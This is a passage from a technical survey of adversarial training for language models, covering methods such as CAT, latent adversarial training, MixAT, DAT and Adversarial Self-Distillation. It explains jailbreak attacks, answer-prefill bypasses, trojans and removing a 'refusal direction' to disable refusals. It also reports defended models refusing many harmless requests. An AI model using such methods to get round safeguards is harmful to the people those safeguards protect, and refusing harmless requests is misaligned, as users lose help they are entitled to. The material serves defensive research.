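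R2D2 needs 2,570 passes through the model to update one altered request, and CAT needs 20. Xhonneux and colleagues count 165.6 million passes for a full R2D2 run and 234,000 for CAT, a 708-fold difference. But they assume that R2D2 runs for 2,000 steps with 32 attacked requests in each. With the 500 steps and eight requests that Mazeika and colleagues report, R2D2 needs about 10 million passes, or 44 times as many as CAT. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) shows a still smaller difference in computing time, listing 128 GPU-hours for R2D2 and about 13 for CAT on a model of the same size.

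R2D2's away term is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the harmful answer. This is 0.69 when p is 50% but only 0.01 when p is 1%, so lowering p further barely reduces the loss. Xhonneux and colleagues couldn't get a model that was both robust and useful with this term. They used log p instead, which keeps falling, from −4.6 at 1% to −9.2 at 0.01%. But this term tended to dominate the loss, and models stopped answering harmless requests. They therefore capped it, in most runs at −5, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.7%.

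They also developed a second version, CAPO, that needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the model under attack with the original model on the unaltered request, and minimises

(h − 1/(2β))², where h = log[P(refusal | x′) / P₀(refusal | x)] − log[P(harmful answer | x′) / P₀(harmful answer | x)]

P₀ is the original model's probability and β is a constant. With β = 0.25, the target for h is 2, which means the model should favour refusal over the harmful answer about 7.4 times (e²) as strongly as the original did, even under attack. The loss rises again if h exceeds 2, so training has a natural stopping point.

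These are some of the results, from 40 harmful and 40 harmless requests per model:

| Model and training | GCG succeeds | PAIR succeeds | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, original | 25% | 40% | 97.5% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 5% | 40% | 65% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Gemma-2B, original | 70% | 27.5% | 100% |
| Gemma-2B, CAT | 5% | 15% | 100% |
| Gemma-2B, CAPO | 17.5% | 12.5% | 100% |
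| Mistral-7B, original | 87.5% | 90% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 17.5% | 77.5% | 100% |

Training on embeddings clearly protects against GCG, a token-level attack not used in training. Protection against attacks that rewrite the request, such as PAIR, is much less reliable. After CAT, Phi-3-Mini refused about a third of the harmless requests, and PAIR still succeeded as often as before, so on those requests the training made the model more cautious but no better at recognising harm.

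The attacks during training are essential. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma with the same kind of preference objective but no attacks, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 points, compared with 52.5 points for CAPO. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, and suggest using embedding attacks, which need less compute, as a stand-in for GCG. The p-value they give (0.0075) is consistent with a sample of only four models, so the correlation needs more evidence.

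### Searching over inner activations

Latent adversarial training makes its changes deeper in the network. The inner layers of a language model represent a request in more abstract terms than its tokens do, so a small change to the activations might set off a harmful answer that would take a very long search to set off with words. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, hoped in this way to fix failures that developers hadn't discovered. They split the model into the layers before the attack, f, and the layers after it, g, and solve

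min over θ of Σ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y)

This is Mądry and colleagues' objective with δ moved from the input to an inner layer. The attack is untargeted, meaning it only makes the correct output y less likely.

The results for generated text, which covered trojans but not jailbreaks, were mixed. Casper and colleagues planted eight trojans in Llama-2-7B-chat, each a keyword that triggers a nonsensical reply. They then trained the model on clean text with different kinds of attack to see which would remove the trojans. Latent attacks worked better than embedding attacks on one dataset and worse on another. In some runs, every kind of training they tried, including training with random changes, entrenched the trojans.

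Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, made the attack targeted. It changes the activations to make a chosen harmful answer more likely and the refusal less likely, and they train the model to do the opposite under the same changes. They attack four layers spread through the network, each with its own limit on the size of the changes, and only at the tokens of the request. For the third term, they either train on good answers from UltraChat or penalise any shift in the model's predictions on those conversations. They found that the penalty usually preserved more of the model's ability.

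For Llama-3-8B, they compared ordinary refusal training (the same towards and away terms with no attack) with a version that adds embedding and latent attacks:

| | Original | Refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG succeeds | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| PAIR succeeds | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attack that supplies the start of the answer succeeds | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
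| Correct on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Benign compliance | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

Refusal training alone accounts for most of the improvement against GCG, unlike in the test on Gemma. Adversarial training made the biggest difference against PAIR, where refusal training didn't help at all. The table doesn't show how much of the effect came from the latent attacks and how much from the embedding attacks. On Llama-2-7B, Sheshadri and colleagues also tried embedding attacks alone, and combining the two kinds of attack gave the most robust model on average. The combination needed less than 1/700 as many passes as R2D2, but about 1/36 as many GPU-hours.

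The benign compliance of 99.8% was measured on requests that GPT-4 wrote in the style of the harmful ones, an easier test that missed most of the model's over-refusal. On XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts designed to reveal over-refusal, Dékány and colleagues found that the released version of this model answered only 63.6%, compared with 98.0% for the original.

Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that latent training might remove a harmful ability where ordinary fine-tuning only suppresses it. They tested this by making models unlearn dangerous knowledge of biology and hacking, then retraining them briefly on two examples of the forgotten text. The models recovered 59.9% of the lost performance on average with latent training and 74.7% without it. Since two examples were enough to restore more than half of the lost performance, latent training still mostly suppressed the knowledge rather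 than removing it.

### Combining words and vectors

Dékány and colleagues' method, MixAT, addresses the weakness against rewritten requests. It first paraphrases the harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, then searches for the worst change to the embeddings of the paraphrase. The allowed set is

{x′ + δ : x′ is a paraphrase of x, ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε}

By default, half of the training batches start from a paraphrase and half from the plain request. The loss has the same three terms as before.

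To see which ingredient matters, *MixAT* compares several versions on Zephyr-7B. The best-of-attacks rate counts a request as broken if any of seven kinds of attack succeeds, including simply asking. It comes from 40 harmful requests, so one request is worth 2.5 points. Benign compliance is the share of XSTest prompts that the model answers:

| Trained on | GCG | Persuasive paraphrases | Best-of-attacks rate | Benign compliance |
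|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 85.0% | 87.5% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Paraphrases only | 55.0% | 2.5% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Embedding changes only (CAT) | 12.5% | 25.0% | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| Both, in separate batches | 10.0% | 2.5% | 22.5% | 47.2% |
| Embedding changes on top of paraphrases (MixAT) | 12.5% | 0% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with some GCG attacks added | 2.5% | 0% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

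Using only paraphrases or only embedding changes leaves most requests open to at least one attack, and using both leaves far fewer open. Applying the embedding changes to the paraphrases seems slightly more robust than using the two separately, but the 7.5-point gap is only three requests. The difference in benign compliance, 74.0% against 47.2%, is much clearer.

Embedding changes also appear to cause most of the over-refusal. On all four models compared, training on paraphrases alone preserved far more compliance with harmless requests than CAT did. One possible reason is that the region of embeddings around a harmful request also includes representations close to those of harmless requests, and the model learns to refuse them all. Dékány and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

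MixAT reduces benign compliance more on newer and larger models. For Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model Dékány and colleagues trained, the best-of-attacks rate fell from 100% to 7.5%, but benign compliance fell from 98.8% to 47.2%. For Llama-3-8B, the best-of-attacks rate was 25.0% and benign compliance was 40.0%. Scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests barely changed, which explains why they could describe the models as keeping their usefulness, but such tests mostly measure knowledge rather than whether a model complies with benign requests.

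Adversarial training works better when the attacks are updated as the model changes. When Dékány and colleagues generated all the attacks in advance using the original model, the best-of-attacks rate on Llama-3-8B rose from 25.0% to 52.5%. Adversarial training on images regenerates its attacks throughout for the same reason.

Training Zephyr-7B with MixAT cost about $11, compared with $20 for CAT and $192 for R2D2. Adding GCG attacks to a tenth of the training examples raised the cost to about $80.

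Comparing attack success rates across papers requires caution. PAIR succeeded against the released R2D2 model on 7.5% of requests in Dékány and colleagues' tests but on 60% in Xhonneux and colleagues' table, although both used 40 requests from HarmBench. The next section compares the methods under the same conditions.

### Why protection carries over to other attacks

All these methods depend on robustness to one kind of attack carrying over to another. Researchers have proved that this happens in a much simpler model.

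Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, studied attacks that append tokens to a request, as GCG does. Longer additions work better but take much more computation to find. They asked how long the additions must be during training to protect a model against long ones later.

They analysed a transformer with a single layer and linear attention, which leaves out a nonlinear step (softmax) that real transformers use. Its task is regression. The prompt contains N examples, each a vector xᵢ with a label yᵢ = w·xᵢ, and the model has to predict the label of a new vector x_q. The hidden weights w differ from prompt to prompt, so the model has to work them out from the examples. In the simplest case, its prediction is

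ŷ = (1/N) Σ yᵢ xᵢᵀ W x_q

where W is a matrix that the model learns in training. The attacker appends M more examples and may move each of their vectors by up to ε in ℓ2 distance. In this simplest case, the best move for the attacker is to push every vector along W x_q, up or down according to the sign of its label. The prediction then shifts by ε‖W x_q‖ times the sum of the |yᵢ| over the added examples, divided by the total number of examples. As in the cat-and-dog classifier, many small changes add up, and the model can weaken all of them by learning smaller weights.

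Fu and colleagues proved an upper bound on the error under attack that grows with

√M_test / M_train

where M_train and M_test are the numbers of added examples in training and in the later attack. If the attacker's addition becomes four times as long, the additions in training only have to be twice as long to keep this ratio the same.

The proof assumes that the vectors and hidden weights follow Gaussian distributions, that the model starts from particular weights, and that training proceeds in infinitely small steps. It also averages over all possible prompts instead of a finite training set. Real chatbots have dozens of layers and choose among discrete tokens, and refusing a request is a very different task from predicting a number. Fu and colleagues cite experiments in which linear transformers behaved similarly to ordinary ones, but those experiments don't show that the same formula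 applies to jailbreaks.

They also trained five real language models against GCG with additions of different lengths, and found that attack success rates rose with the same ratio. Training on additions of 20 tokens reduced the success of attacks with up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every experiment. These results support the general relationship for appended tokens. Neither the proof nor these tests cover an attacker who rewrites the request.

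An April 2026 extension of the theory covers embedding attacks. For linear transformers on the same regression task, it bounds the error under token attacks, and the bound falls as training allows larger changes to the embeddings. The bound also depends on the singular values of the model's embedding matrix, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches vectors in different directions. Adding a penalty based on these values improved the balance between robustness and usefulness in real language models.

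The budget in embedding training is probably too small for the allowed changes around a request to reach any other token, so the training probably doesn't work by covering the tokens an attacker could use. Two embeddings of average length at right angles are 1.41 average lengths apart, about 19 times the budget of 0.075 that Xhonneux and colleagues used for Zephyr-7B. A possible explanation, based on the linear model, is that learning to resist small changes leads to smaller weights, which weaken the effect of large changes too. Whether something similar happens in a real chatbot is an open question.

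### Harder examples and cheaper training

The methods so far average the loss over all attacked requests, so a few requests that remain easy to break have little influence. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, introduced WARDEN, which gives these requests more weight. It minimises the worst weighted average of the losses, with a limit r on how far the weights may move from being equal. This comes down to minimising

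λr + (λ + κ) · log(average of exp(loss / (λ + κ)))

WARDEN gives each request a weight proportional to exp(loss / (λ + κ)), where κ is a constant that keeps training stable and λ is a value that WARDEN adjusts during training. Suppose three requests have a loss of 1 and a fourth has a loss of 5. If λ + κ is 100, the fourth gets 26% of the weight, close to an equal share of 25%. It gets 48% if λ + κ is 4, and 95% if λ + κ is 1.

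WARDEN can be added to CAT, CAPO or MixAT without changing the attacks. It helped most where many attacks still succeeded. On Mistral-7B, it lowered CAPO's average attack success rate from 44.1% to 20.6%, and on Zephyr-7B from 22.6% to 12.1%. Improvements to CAT and MixAT were smaller because their rates were already low. On Llama-3-8B, one version of WARDEN with CAT reduced the average attack success rate to zero, but the model answered only 65% of a set of simple, harmless requests. Another version lowered the attack success rate from 6.25% to 4.5% and kept usefulness close to CAT's.

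These averages cover direct requests, human-written jailbreaks, GCG, and AutoDAN, which searches for jailbreaks automatically. They exclude PAIR and persuasive paraphrases, which had been among the most successful attacks on CAT, so WARDEN's results don't show whether it fixes CAT's main weakness.

Other work reduces the number of weights that training has to change. Xhonneux and colleagues already used low-rank adapters, which leave each original weight matrix W₀ fixed and add the product of two much thinner matrices, A and B. Developers can adjust the strength of the defence after training by scaling this product by a factor s, so that the weights become W₀ + sAB. Dékány and colleagues tried values of s from 0 to 1.5 and found that attacks succeeded less often as s increased, but above 1 the models began to refuse many more harmless requests. For MixAT, values between 0.5 and 1 kept most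 of the robustness with little loss of usefulness.

He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, went further for language models that serve as classifiers. They freeze the whole model and train only a small correction to the activations at one layer:

h → h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The rows of R define a few directions in the activation h, and the correction replaces h's values in those directions with learned ones. This method trains 0.0118% as many parameters as full fine-tuning, or roughly 800,000 for a model with seven billion weights.

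Finding the attacks still takes about two thirds of the computation in latent adversarial training with eight search steps. A method by He and colleagues therefore uses a smaller copy of the model to find the attacks, then applies them to the full model. The copy leaves out the quarter of neurons in one type of block that matter least to the loss. Together, the two changes reduced computation per training step by 29.6% on average, with a moderate loss of robustness.

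They also found that the correction fails if it covers only the last token, even though the classifier reads its answer there. Attention in the next layer brings in information from earlier tokens, including those the attacker changed. Correcting a longer stretch of tokens at the end of the input, in an early or middle layer, worked much better.

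## Gaps in training data: rephrased requests and unsafe openings

R2D2 cut GCG's success rate to 5.9%, but it protects a model poorly when the same request is put in other ordinary words. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) reports that simple rewordings obtained harmful answers from R2D2 for 98 of 100 requests, compared with 23 for the original wording. Some of the increase comes from allowing up to 20 attempts per request, but on GPT-4o a single rewording per request raised the success rate from 1% to 57%.

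Fine-tuning another model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to refuse reworded requests fixed this failure. When such examples made up 5% of the training data, the attack success rate on new requests fell from 74% to 0%, but refusals of borderline harmless prompts rose from 3% to 22%. This remedy also depends on developers knowing about the rewording in advance.

### Risk on the training set and risk in ordinary language

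Most of the methods in the previous section start from a fixed set of harmful requests and search for the worst change near each one. For a request x and a harmful answer y, the robust loss is the loss under that worst change:

ℓ(x, y) = max over allowed δ of L(x + δ, y)

We can average this loss in two ways:

- **Empirical robust risk** is the average over the n pairs in the training set, (1/n) Σ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ).
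- **Population robust risk** is the average over all the requests and answers that occur in real language, each counted as often as it occurs. This is E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ℓ(x, y)], with x and y drawn from the true distribution q.

Training lowers the empirical risk, but users and attackers encounter the population risk, which can be much higher. Suppose people phrase some request in ten equally common ways and the training set contains one of them. After training, the robust loss is 0.1 around that phrasing and 3 around each of the others. The empirical risk is 0.1, but the population risk is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.71. A stronger search around the known phrasing would not reveal the problem. WARDEN, the reweighting method from Zhang and colleagues, wouldn't either, because it can only shift weight between requests already in the training set.

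Schmidt and colleagues found the same gap in image classifiers, and later work narrowed it with images generated by diffusion models. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch et al., 2026) applied a similar remedy to language models.

### Distributional Adversarial Training

An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it can predict an answer from a request but has no direct way to infer which requests might have led to a given answer. A diffusion language model learns to fill in missing tokens anywhere in a text, so it can start from a harmful answer and generate requests that would naturally come before it.

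Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT) uses such a model as follows:

1. Take 100 harmful behaviours from HarmBench's training set. A behaviour is one harmful task, which people could ask for in many ways, and each comes with a harmful answer.
2. Have the diffusion model, LLaDA-8B, write 1,000 requests to fit each answer.
3. Try these requests on the model that is to be trained, score its replies with a judge model, and keep the 16 most successful requests per behaviour, or 1,600 in total.
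4. For each of these requests, search for the changes to its embeddings that make the harmful answer most likely, as continuous adversarial training (CAT) does.
5. Update the weights so that, under those changes, the harmful answer becomes less likely and a refusal more likely.

The training loss is the average, over these requests and answers, of

max over δ of [log P(harmful answer | x + δ) − log P(refusal | x + δ)]

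plus a penalty for changing the model's predictions on ordinary conversations. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is 0 when they are identical.

Hu and colleagues limited the number of search steps but not the size of the embedding changes. They also trained their CAT models without a size limit, so a small perturbation budget can't explain CAT's failures in the comparison below.

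### What the bound assumes

Hu and colleagues also prove that the risk on the diffusion model's requests stays close to the population risk:

|population risk − risk on generated requests| ≤ 2Mε

Here M is the largest absolute value of the robust loss. The symbol ε is the average total variation distance between the true distribution of requests that go with a harmful answer and the distribution of requests the diffusion model generates for it. This ε is different from a perturbation budget. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcomes in common.

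The proof uses the fact that if a function's values lie between −M and M, its averages under two distributions differ by at most 2M times the total variation distance between them. Applying this to the robust loss for each harmful answer, then averaging over the answers, gives the bound. With M = 10 and ε = 0.1, for example, the two risks differ by at most 2. Raising ε to 1 gives a bound of 20, which is uninformative because any two averages of numbers between −10 and 10 differ by at most 20.

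Nobody has measured ε for LLaDA. The loss also has no finite maximum unless developers cap it, and Hu and colleagues removed the caps from CAT's loss because this made models more robust. The bound covers everything the diffusion model might write, whereas DAT trains on 16 requests chosen from every 1,000. The theorem therefore explains why a better generator should help, but doesn't guarantee anything about the trained models. Its proof averages only over harmful answers, so it doesn't cover how a model treats harmless requests.

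### Results against earlier defences

Hu and colleagues tested each model on 100 harmful requests from the standard JailbreakBench collection. Besides GCG and PAIR, they used three attacks that rely on many attempts. "Direct" repeats the original request 1,000 times, "Best-of-N" sends 1,000 randomly garbled copies, and "Inpainting" sends 1,024 requests written by a diffusion model. The last column shows the best-of-attacks rate. Circuit breakers, which the next section explains, disrupt a model's activations when it starts to produce harmful text.

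| Model and defence | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Direct | Inpainting | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Latent adversarial training | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 13% | 92% | 94% |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% |
| Diffusion requests only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% |
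| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 92% | 45% | 98% | 27% | 99% | 100% |
| CAT | 9% | 14% | 11% | 0% | 92% | 93% |
| MixAT with GCG | 5% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 75% | 75% |
| DAT | 5% | 0% | 2% | 1% | 14% | 18% |

DAT's best-of-attacks rates of 36% and 18% are far below the earlier defences' rates, all 75% or higher. Nearly all of this advantage comes from Inpainting, which generates its requests in the same way as DAT's training data, though for different behaviours. Without Inpainting, at most 10% of the requests would have succeeded against MixAT on Llama, compared with 8–18% for DAT. The test also didn't include the plain rewordings and translations that Hu and colleagues say led them to develop DAT.

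Even so, the Inpainting column shows a serious weakness in the other methods. *MixAT* already combined paraphrases with embedding changes, but its models still failed on three quarters of the requests. Inpainting requests also transfer better to other models. When Hu and colleagues reused attacks found on Llama-3-8B against five other models, including two with defences, the Inpainting requests succeeded more often than those from GCG or Best-of-N.

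In the row for diffusion requests only, which leaves out embedding changes, inpainting succeeds on just 23% of requests, but Best-of-N succeeds on 88% and GCG on 20%. More varied requests and a worst-case search around each one evidently correct different failures, so DAT needs both.

When Hu and colleagues trained Llama with one request per behaviour, Inpainting succeeded on 54% of the test requests. With 16 requests per behaviour, it succeeded on 22%. The paper's main comparison gives 32% for the same attack on a model also trained with 16 requests per behaviour, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. An uncertainty of ten points is too small to account for the drop from 54%.

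The choice of requests mattered more than their number. Training on the 16 least successful of the 1,000 generated requests left the Inpainting success rate at 61%, worse than training on a single successful one. More data alone therefore doesn't explain DAT's results. Hu and colleagues conclude that training requests must be typical of the language that leads to harmful answers. But they ranked the requests by their success against the model being trained, so the experiment may only show that a model learns little from attacks that already fail.

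### Refusals that are only a few tokens deep

Training on complete refusals teaches a model how to begin and continue a refusal, but not what to do if its answer has already begun with harmful text. This gap could remain even if the training set covered every phrasing of a request.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, so a model can appear safe after learning little more than how to begin. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful test requests with one of two stock phrases. Llama-2-7B without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers started its answers with a refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase.

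The probability of a harmful answer h is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(rest of h | x, h₁)

Training can bring the probability of a harmful answer close to zero by making its first token very unlikely, even if the rest would follow with near certainty. An attacker who controls the start of the answer can then bypass the refusal. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, such attacks succeeded 42.1% of the time with five harmful tokens at the start and 57.0% with 40.

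Qi and colleagues blame the training data. People who write example answers don't write ones that begin to help with a harmful request and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, where the model learns from scores on its own answers, a model that always opens with a refusal never produces a bad opening, so training never penalises what the model would write after a bad opening.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a reason based on the gradient. If the model gives the correct next token a probability p, the gradient that raises that token's score has size 1 − p. At the start of a refusal, p might be 0.05, which gives a gradient of 0.95. Even before this training, a model can continue a refusal it has begun, so for later tokens p might be 0.98 and the gradient only 0.02. Lyu and colleagues prove that if the model is almost certain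 of the later tokens before training, training with small enough steps barely changes its predictions of them. In their measurements, however, the average probability of later tokens was only about 0.5. The gradient there is smaller than at the start but far from zero, so this can be only part of the explanation.

Training on recovery examples fills this gap by teaching a model to refuse even after a harmful answer has begun. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests, and half of the time they placed up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal. Attacks that supply the start of the answer then succeeded only 2.8–4.5% of the time. GCG's success rate also fell, from 36.5% to 18.4%.

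This kind of training works poorly when the harmful text appears later in the answer. When Lyu and colleagues repeated it, 25 harmful tokens at the start of an answer led to a harmful continuation in 3.8% of cases, but the same number placed after the start of a refusal did so in 18.4%. They then turned recovery training into a min-max problem. For each refusal, they compared 32 places where harmful text could interrupt it, chose the one where the model was most likely to continue the harm, and trained the model to return to the refusal from there. After this training, the model continued the harm in 2.7% of cases when the harmful text interrupted a refusal and in 6.5% when it came at the start.

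A harmful opening also seems to affect what the model computes about the request. *From Shallow to Deep* (March 2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to separate harmful from safe requests before the answer began. It reports that the probe's accuracy fell to slightly above chance after a compliant opening. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that the distinction becomes clear again, even deep into an answer, when the tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn are inserted and the activations are read there. The information therefore isn't lost, but the model may not use it while it continues the answer. *ShallowDefend* (2026) instead trains the model to assess the request and state an explicit decision before it answers.

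### Adversarial Self-Distillation

Recovery examples use harmful openings that researchers have chosen in advance. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, instead train a model on the harmful answers that it writes itself when attacked. In distillation, a "student" model learns to match the predictions of a "teacher" model. In Adversarial Self-Distillation (ASD), both are the same model, but they receive different versions of the request:

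1. Attack the current model and collect the altered requests that succeed.
2. Give an altered request to the student, which writes an answer.
3. Give the original request to the teacher, a frozen copy of the model from the start of the round. At each point in the student's answer, the teacher computes how likely it would be to continue with each possible token.
4. If a judge rates the answer harmful, update the student to bring its predictions closer to the teacher's at every token.
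5. After a round of training, make the student the new teacher and collect new attacks.

The teacher usually refuses the original request. For Llama, the researchers also told the teacher that the request was harmful and that it must refuse. They did not include this instruction in the student's input.

At each point in the answer, the loss is

Σ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v)) + p_rest log(p_rest/q_rest)

where p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to token v. The sum covers the teacher's 100 most likely tokens, and p_rest and q_rest are the total probabilities of all other tokens. Suppose there are just two options partway through a harmful answer, to carry on or to turn back. If the student gives them 90% and 10% while the teacher gives them 20% and 80%, the loss is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.8) = 1.15. If the student moves to 30% and 70%, the loss falls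 to 0.03. The same kind of loss on ordinary conversations, with the same prompt for both copies, discourages the student from changing its harmless answers.

### The argument for recovery

Let r(w) be the probability that an answer beginning with the text w ends in a refusal. Akhondzadeh and colleagues prove that training on fixed refusals can leave r(w) undetermined. If w and its continuations never appear in training, two models can have exactly the same training loss even though one always refuses after w and the other never does. Ordinary tests would hardly reveal this difference, because if the models produce w by themselves once in 10,000 answers, their overall refusal rates differ by at most 0.01 percentage points.

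DAT trains on harmful answers, but it only makes the next token of one particular harmful answer less likely. The loss would be the same whether the model replaced that token with a refusal or with a different harmful continuation.

For ASD, they prove that

|r_student(w) − r_teacher(w)| ≤ √(K/2)

where K is the KL divergence between the student's and the teacher's predictions, added up over the rest of the answer and averaged over the answers the student might write. If the teacher recovers 90% of the time and K is 0.02, the student recovers at least 80% of the time. The bound is useful only if the teacher itself recovers and K is small. ASD's loss averages over the tokens instead of adding them up, so a small loss can hide a large K. An average divergence of 0.01 per token adds up to 2.56 over 256 tokens, and the bound is then above 1, which guarantees nothing.

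The two results about fixed refusals assume that a model's predictions after different openings can vary independently. In a real network, the same weights produce all these predictions, so training on one opening can affect predictions after others. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether ASD improves recovery in practice.

### How the two methods compare

Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested ASD on the same 100 requests and ran the released versions of the earlier defences through the same attacks:

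| Model and defence | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Direct | Inpainting | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 91% | 92% | 99% | 29% | 98% | 100% |
| DAT | 6% | 35% | 1% | 1% | 11% | 44% |
| ASD | 0% | 3% | 0% | 1% | 11% | 14% |
| DAT, then ASD | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 59% | 70% | 100% | 37% | 99% | 100% |
| Latent adversarial training | 11% | 56% | 0% | 4% | 92% | 96% |
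| Circuit breakers | 0% | 48% | 59% | 14% | 92% | 98% |
| DAT | 2% | 38% | 0% | 0% | 15% | 47% |
| ASD | 0% | 0% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 8% |

ASD has a lower best-of-attacks rate than DAT on both models, at 14% and 8%, but no model trained with either method answered more than half of XSTest's harmless prompts.

DAT's rates of 44% and 47% are well above the 18% and 36% that Hu and colleagues reported. The main reason is a stronger version of PAIR, which succeeded against DAT on 35% of requests on Qwen and 38% on Llama, up from 0% and 8%. PAIR also did much better against the undefended models, rising from 45% to 92% on Qwen, so the released DAT models don't explain the increase. The other attacks succeeded against DAT about as often as before, or less often. Since PAIR rewrites the whole request, these results suggest that DAT left much of the rewording problem unsolved.

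PAIR also accounts for most of ASD's lead on Qwen. Without PAIR, DAT's best-of-attacks rate would be between 11% and 19%, and ASD's would be 11% or 12%. ASD had an advantage in this test because it was trained on PAIR attacks, though for different harmful behaviours, and DAT wasn't.

Each result comes from a single training run, so we don't know how much the rates would vary between runs. The 8% on Llama is also probably too low, because the researchers trained for ten rounds and chose to report the seventh, which had the lowest best-of-attacks rate on the test requests. The ninth and tenth rounds had rates of 14% and 16%.

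The recovery test gave each model the first few tokens of harmful answers and let it continue. On Qwen, ASD refused more often than DAT at every length tested, from one token to 16. By eight tokens, DAT no longer refused directly and mostly produced broken text, such as a word repeated endlessly, which is harmless but isn't a recovery.

DAT seems to have taught Qwen one particular refusal. When the researchers sampled 100,000 replies to the plain harmful requests, 99.66% of DAT's were the same sentence, while almost all of ASD's were different from one another. DAT also made other refusals less likely than in the original model.

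The recovery result didn't hold on Llama, where ASD was no better than DAT at recovering from an unsafe opening. After eight harmful tokens, DAT refused explicitly 16% of the time and ASD only 6%, and both continued with harmful answers 9% of the time. After 16 tokens, ASD continued with harmful answers 13% of the time and DAT 11%. ASD still had the lowest best-of-attacks rate among the Llama models, so its advantage under attack probably comes mostly from starting fewer harmful answers.

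## Training language models to separate harmful from harmless requests internally

DAT and ASD train a model on the answers it should or shouldn't give. Other methods work on the model's activations, moving those for harmful and harmless requests further apart. These methods build on a discovery about how chatbots refuse requests.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its activations at the tokens just after the instruction. At every layer and token position they computed

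r = average activation on harmful instructions − average activation on harmless instructions

This gave many candidate directions per model. They tested these on another 64 instructions and kept the one that best stopped refusals when removed and caused them when added, while changing little else about the model.

To remove the direction from an activation x, they subtracted the part of x that lies along it, which leaves x − (x·r̂)r̂, where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. For example, if the harmful average in two dimensions is (3, 1) and the harmless average is (1, 1), their difference r is (2, 0). Removing this direction turns the activation (3, 2) into (0, 2), and adding r to the harmless average gives the harmful average.

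Removing the direction at every layer largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, while adding it at one layer made them refuse harmless ones too. For example, one model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

The direction does not fully explain refusal. With it permanently removed, Llama-2 70B gave harmful answers to 62.9% of HarmBench requests, but to only 4.4% when the prompt also included its developer's default instructions. Qwen 72B's default instructions made almost no difference.

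Later work found more than one direction that controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes cones of such directions with up to five dimensions. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues computed separate directions for 11 sets of requests, including hate speech, questions too incomplete to answer, and tasks beyond the model's abilities. Most pairs of these directions were far from identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.4–0.6.

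However, adding any of the 11 refusal directions had nearly the same effect. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together, and the choice of direction mainly affected how the model worded its refusal. Adding a refusal direction to a model's activations therefore makes it more cautious but no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Recognising harm without refusing

The difference of averages mixes harmfulness with refusal, because the harmful instructions were also the ones the models refused. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated the two, finding a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction at the tokens after it. A jailbreak could suppress the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful.

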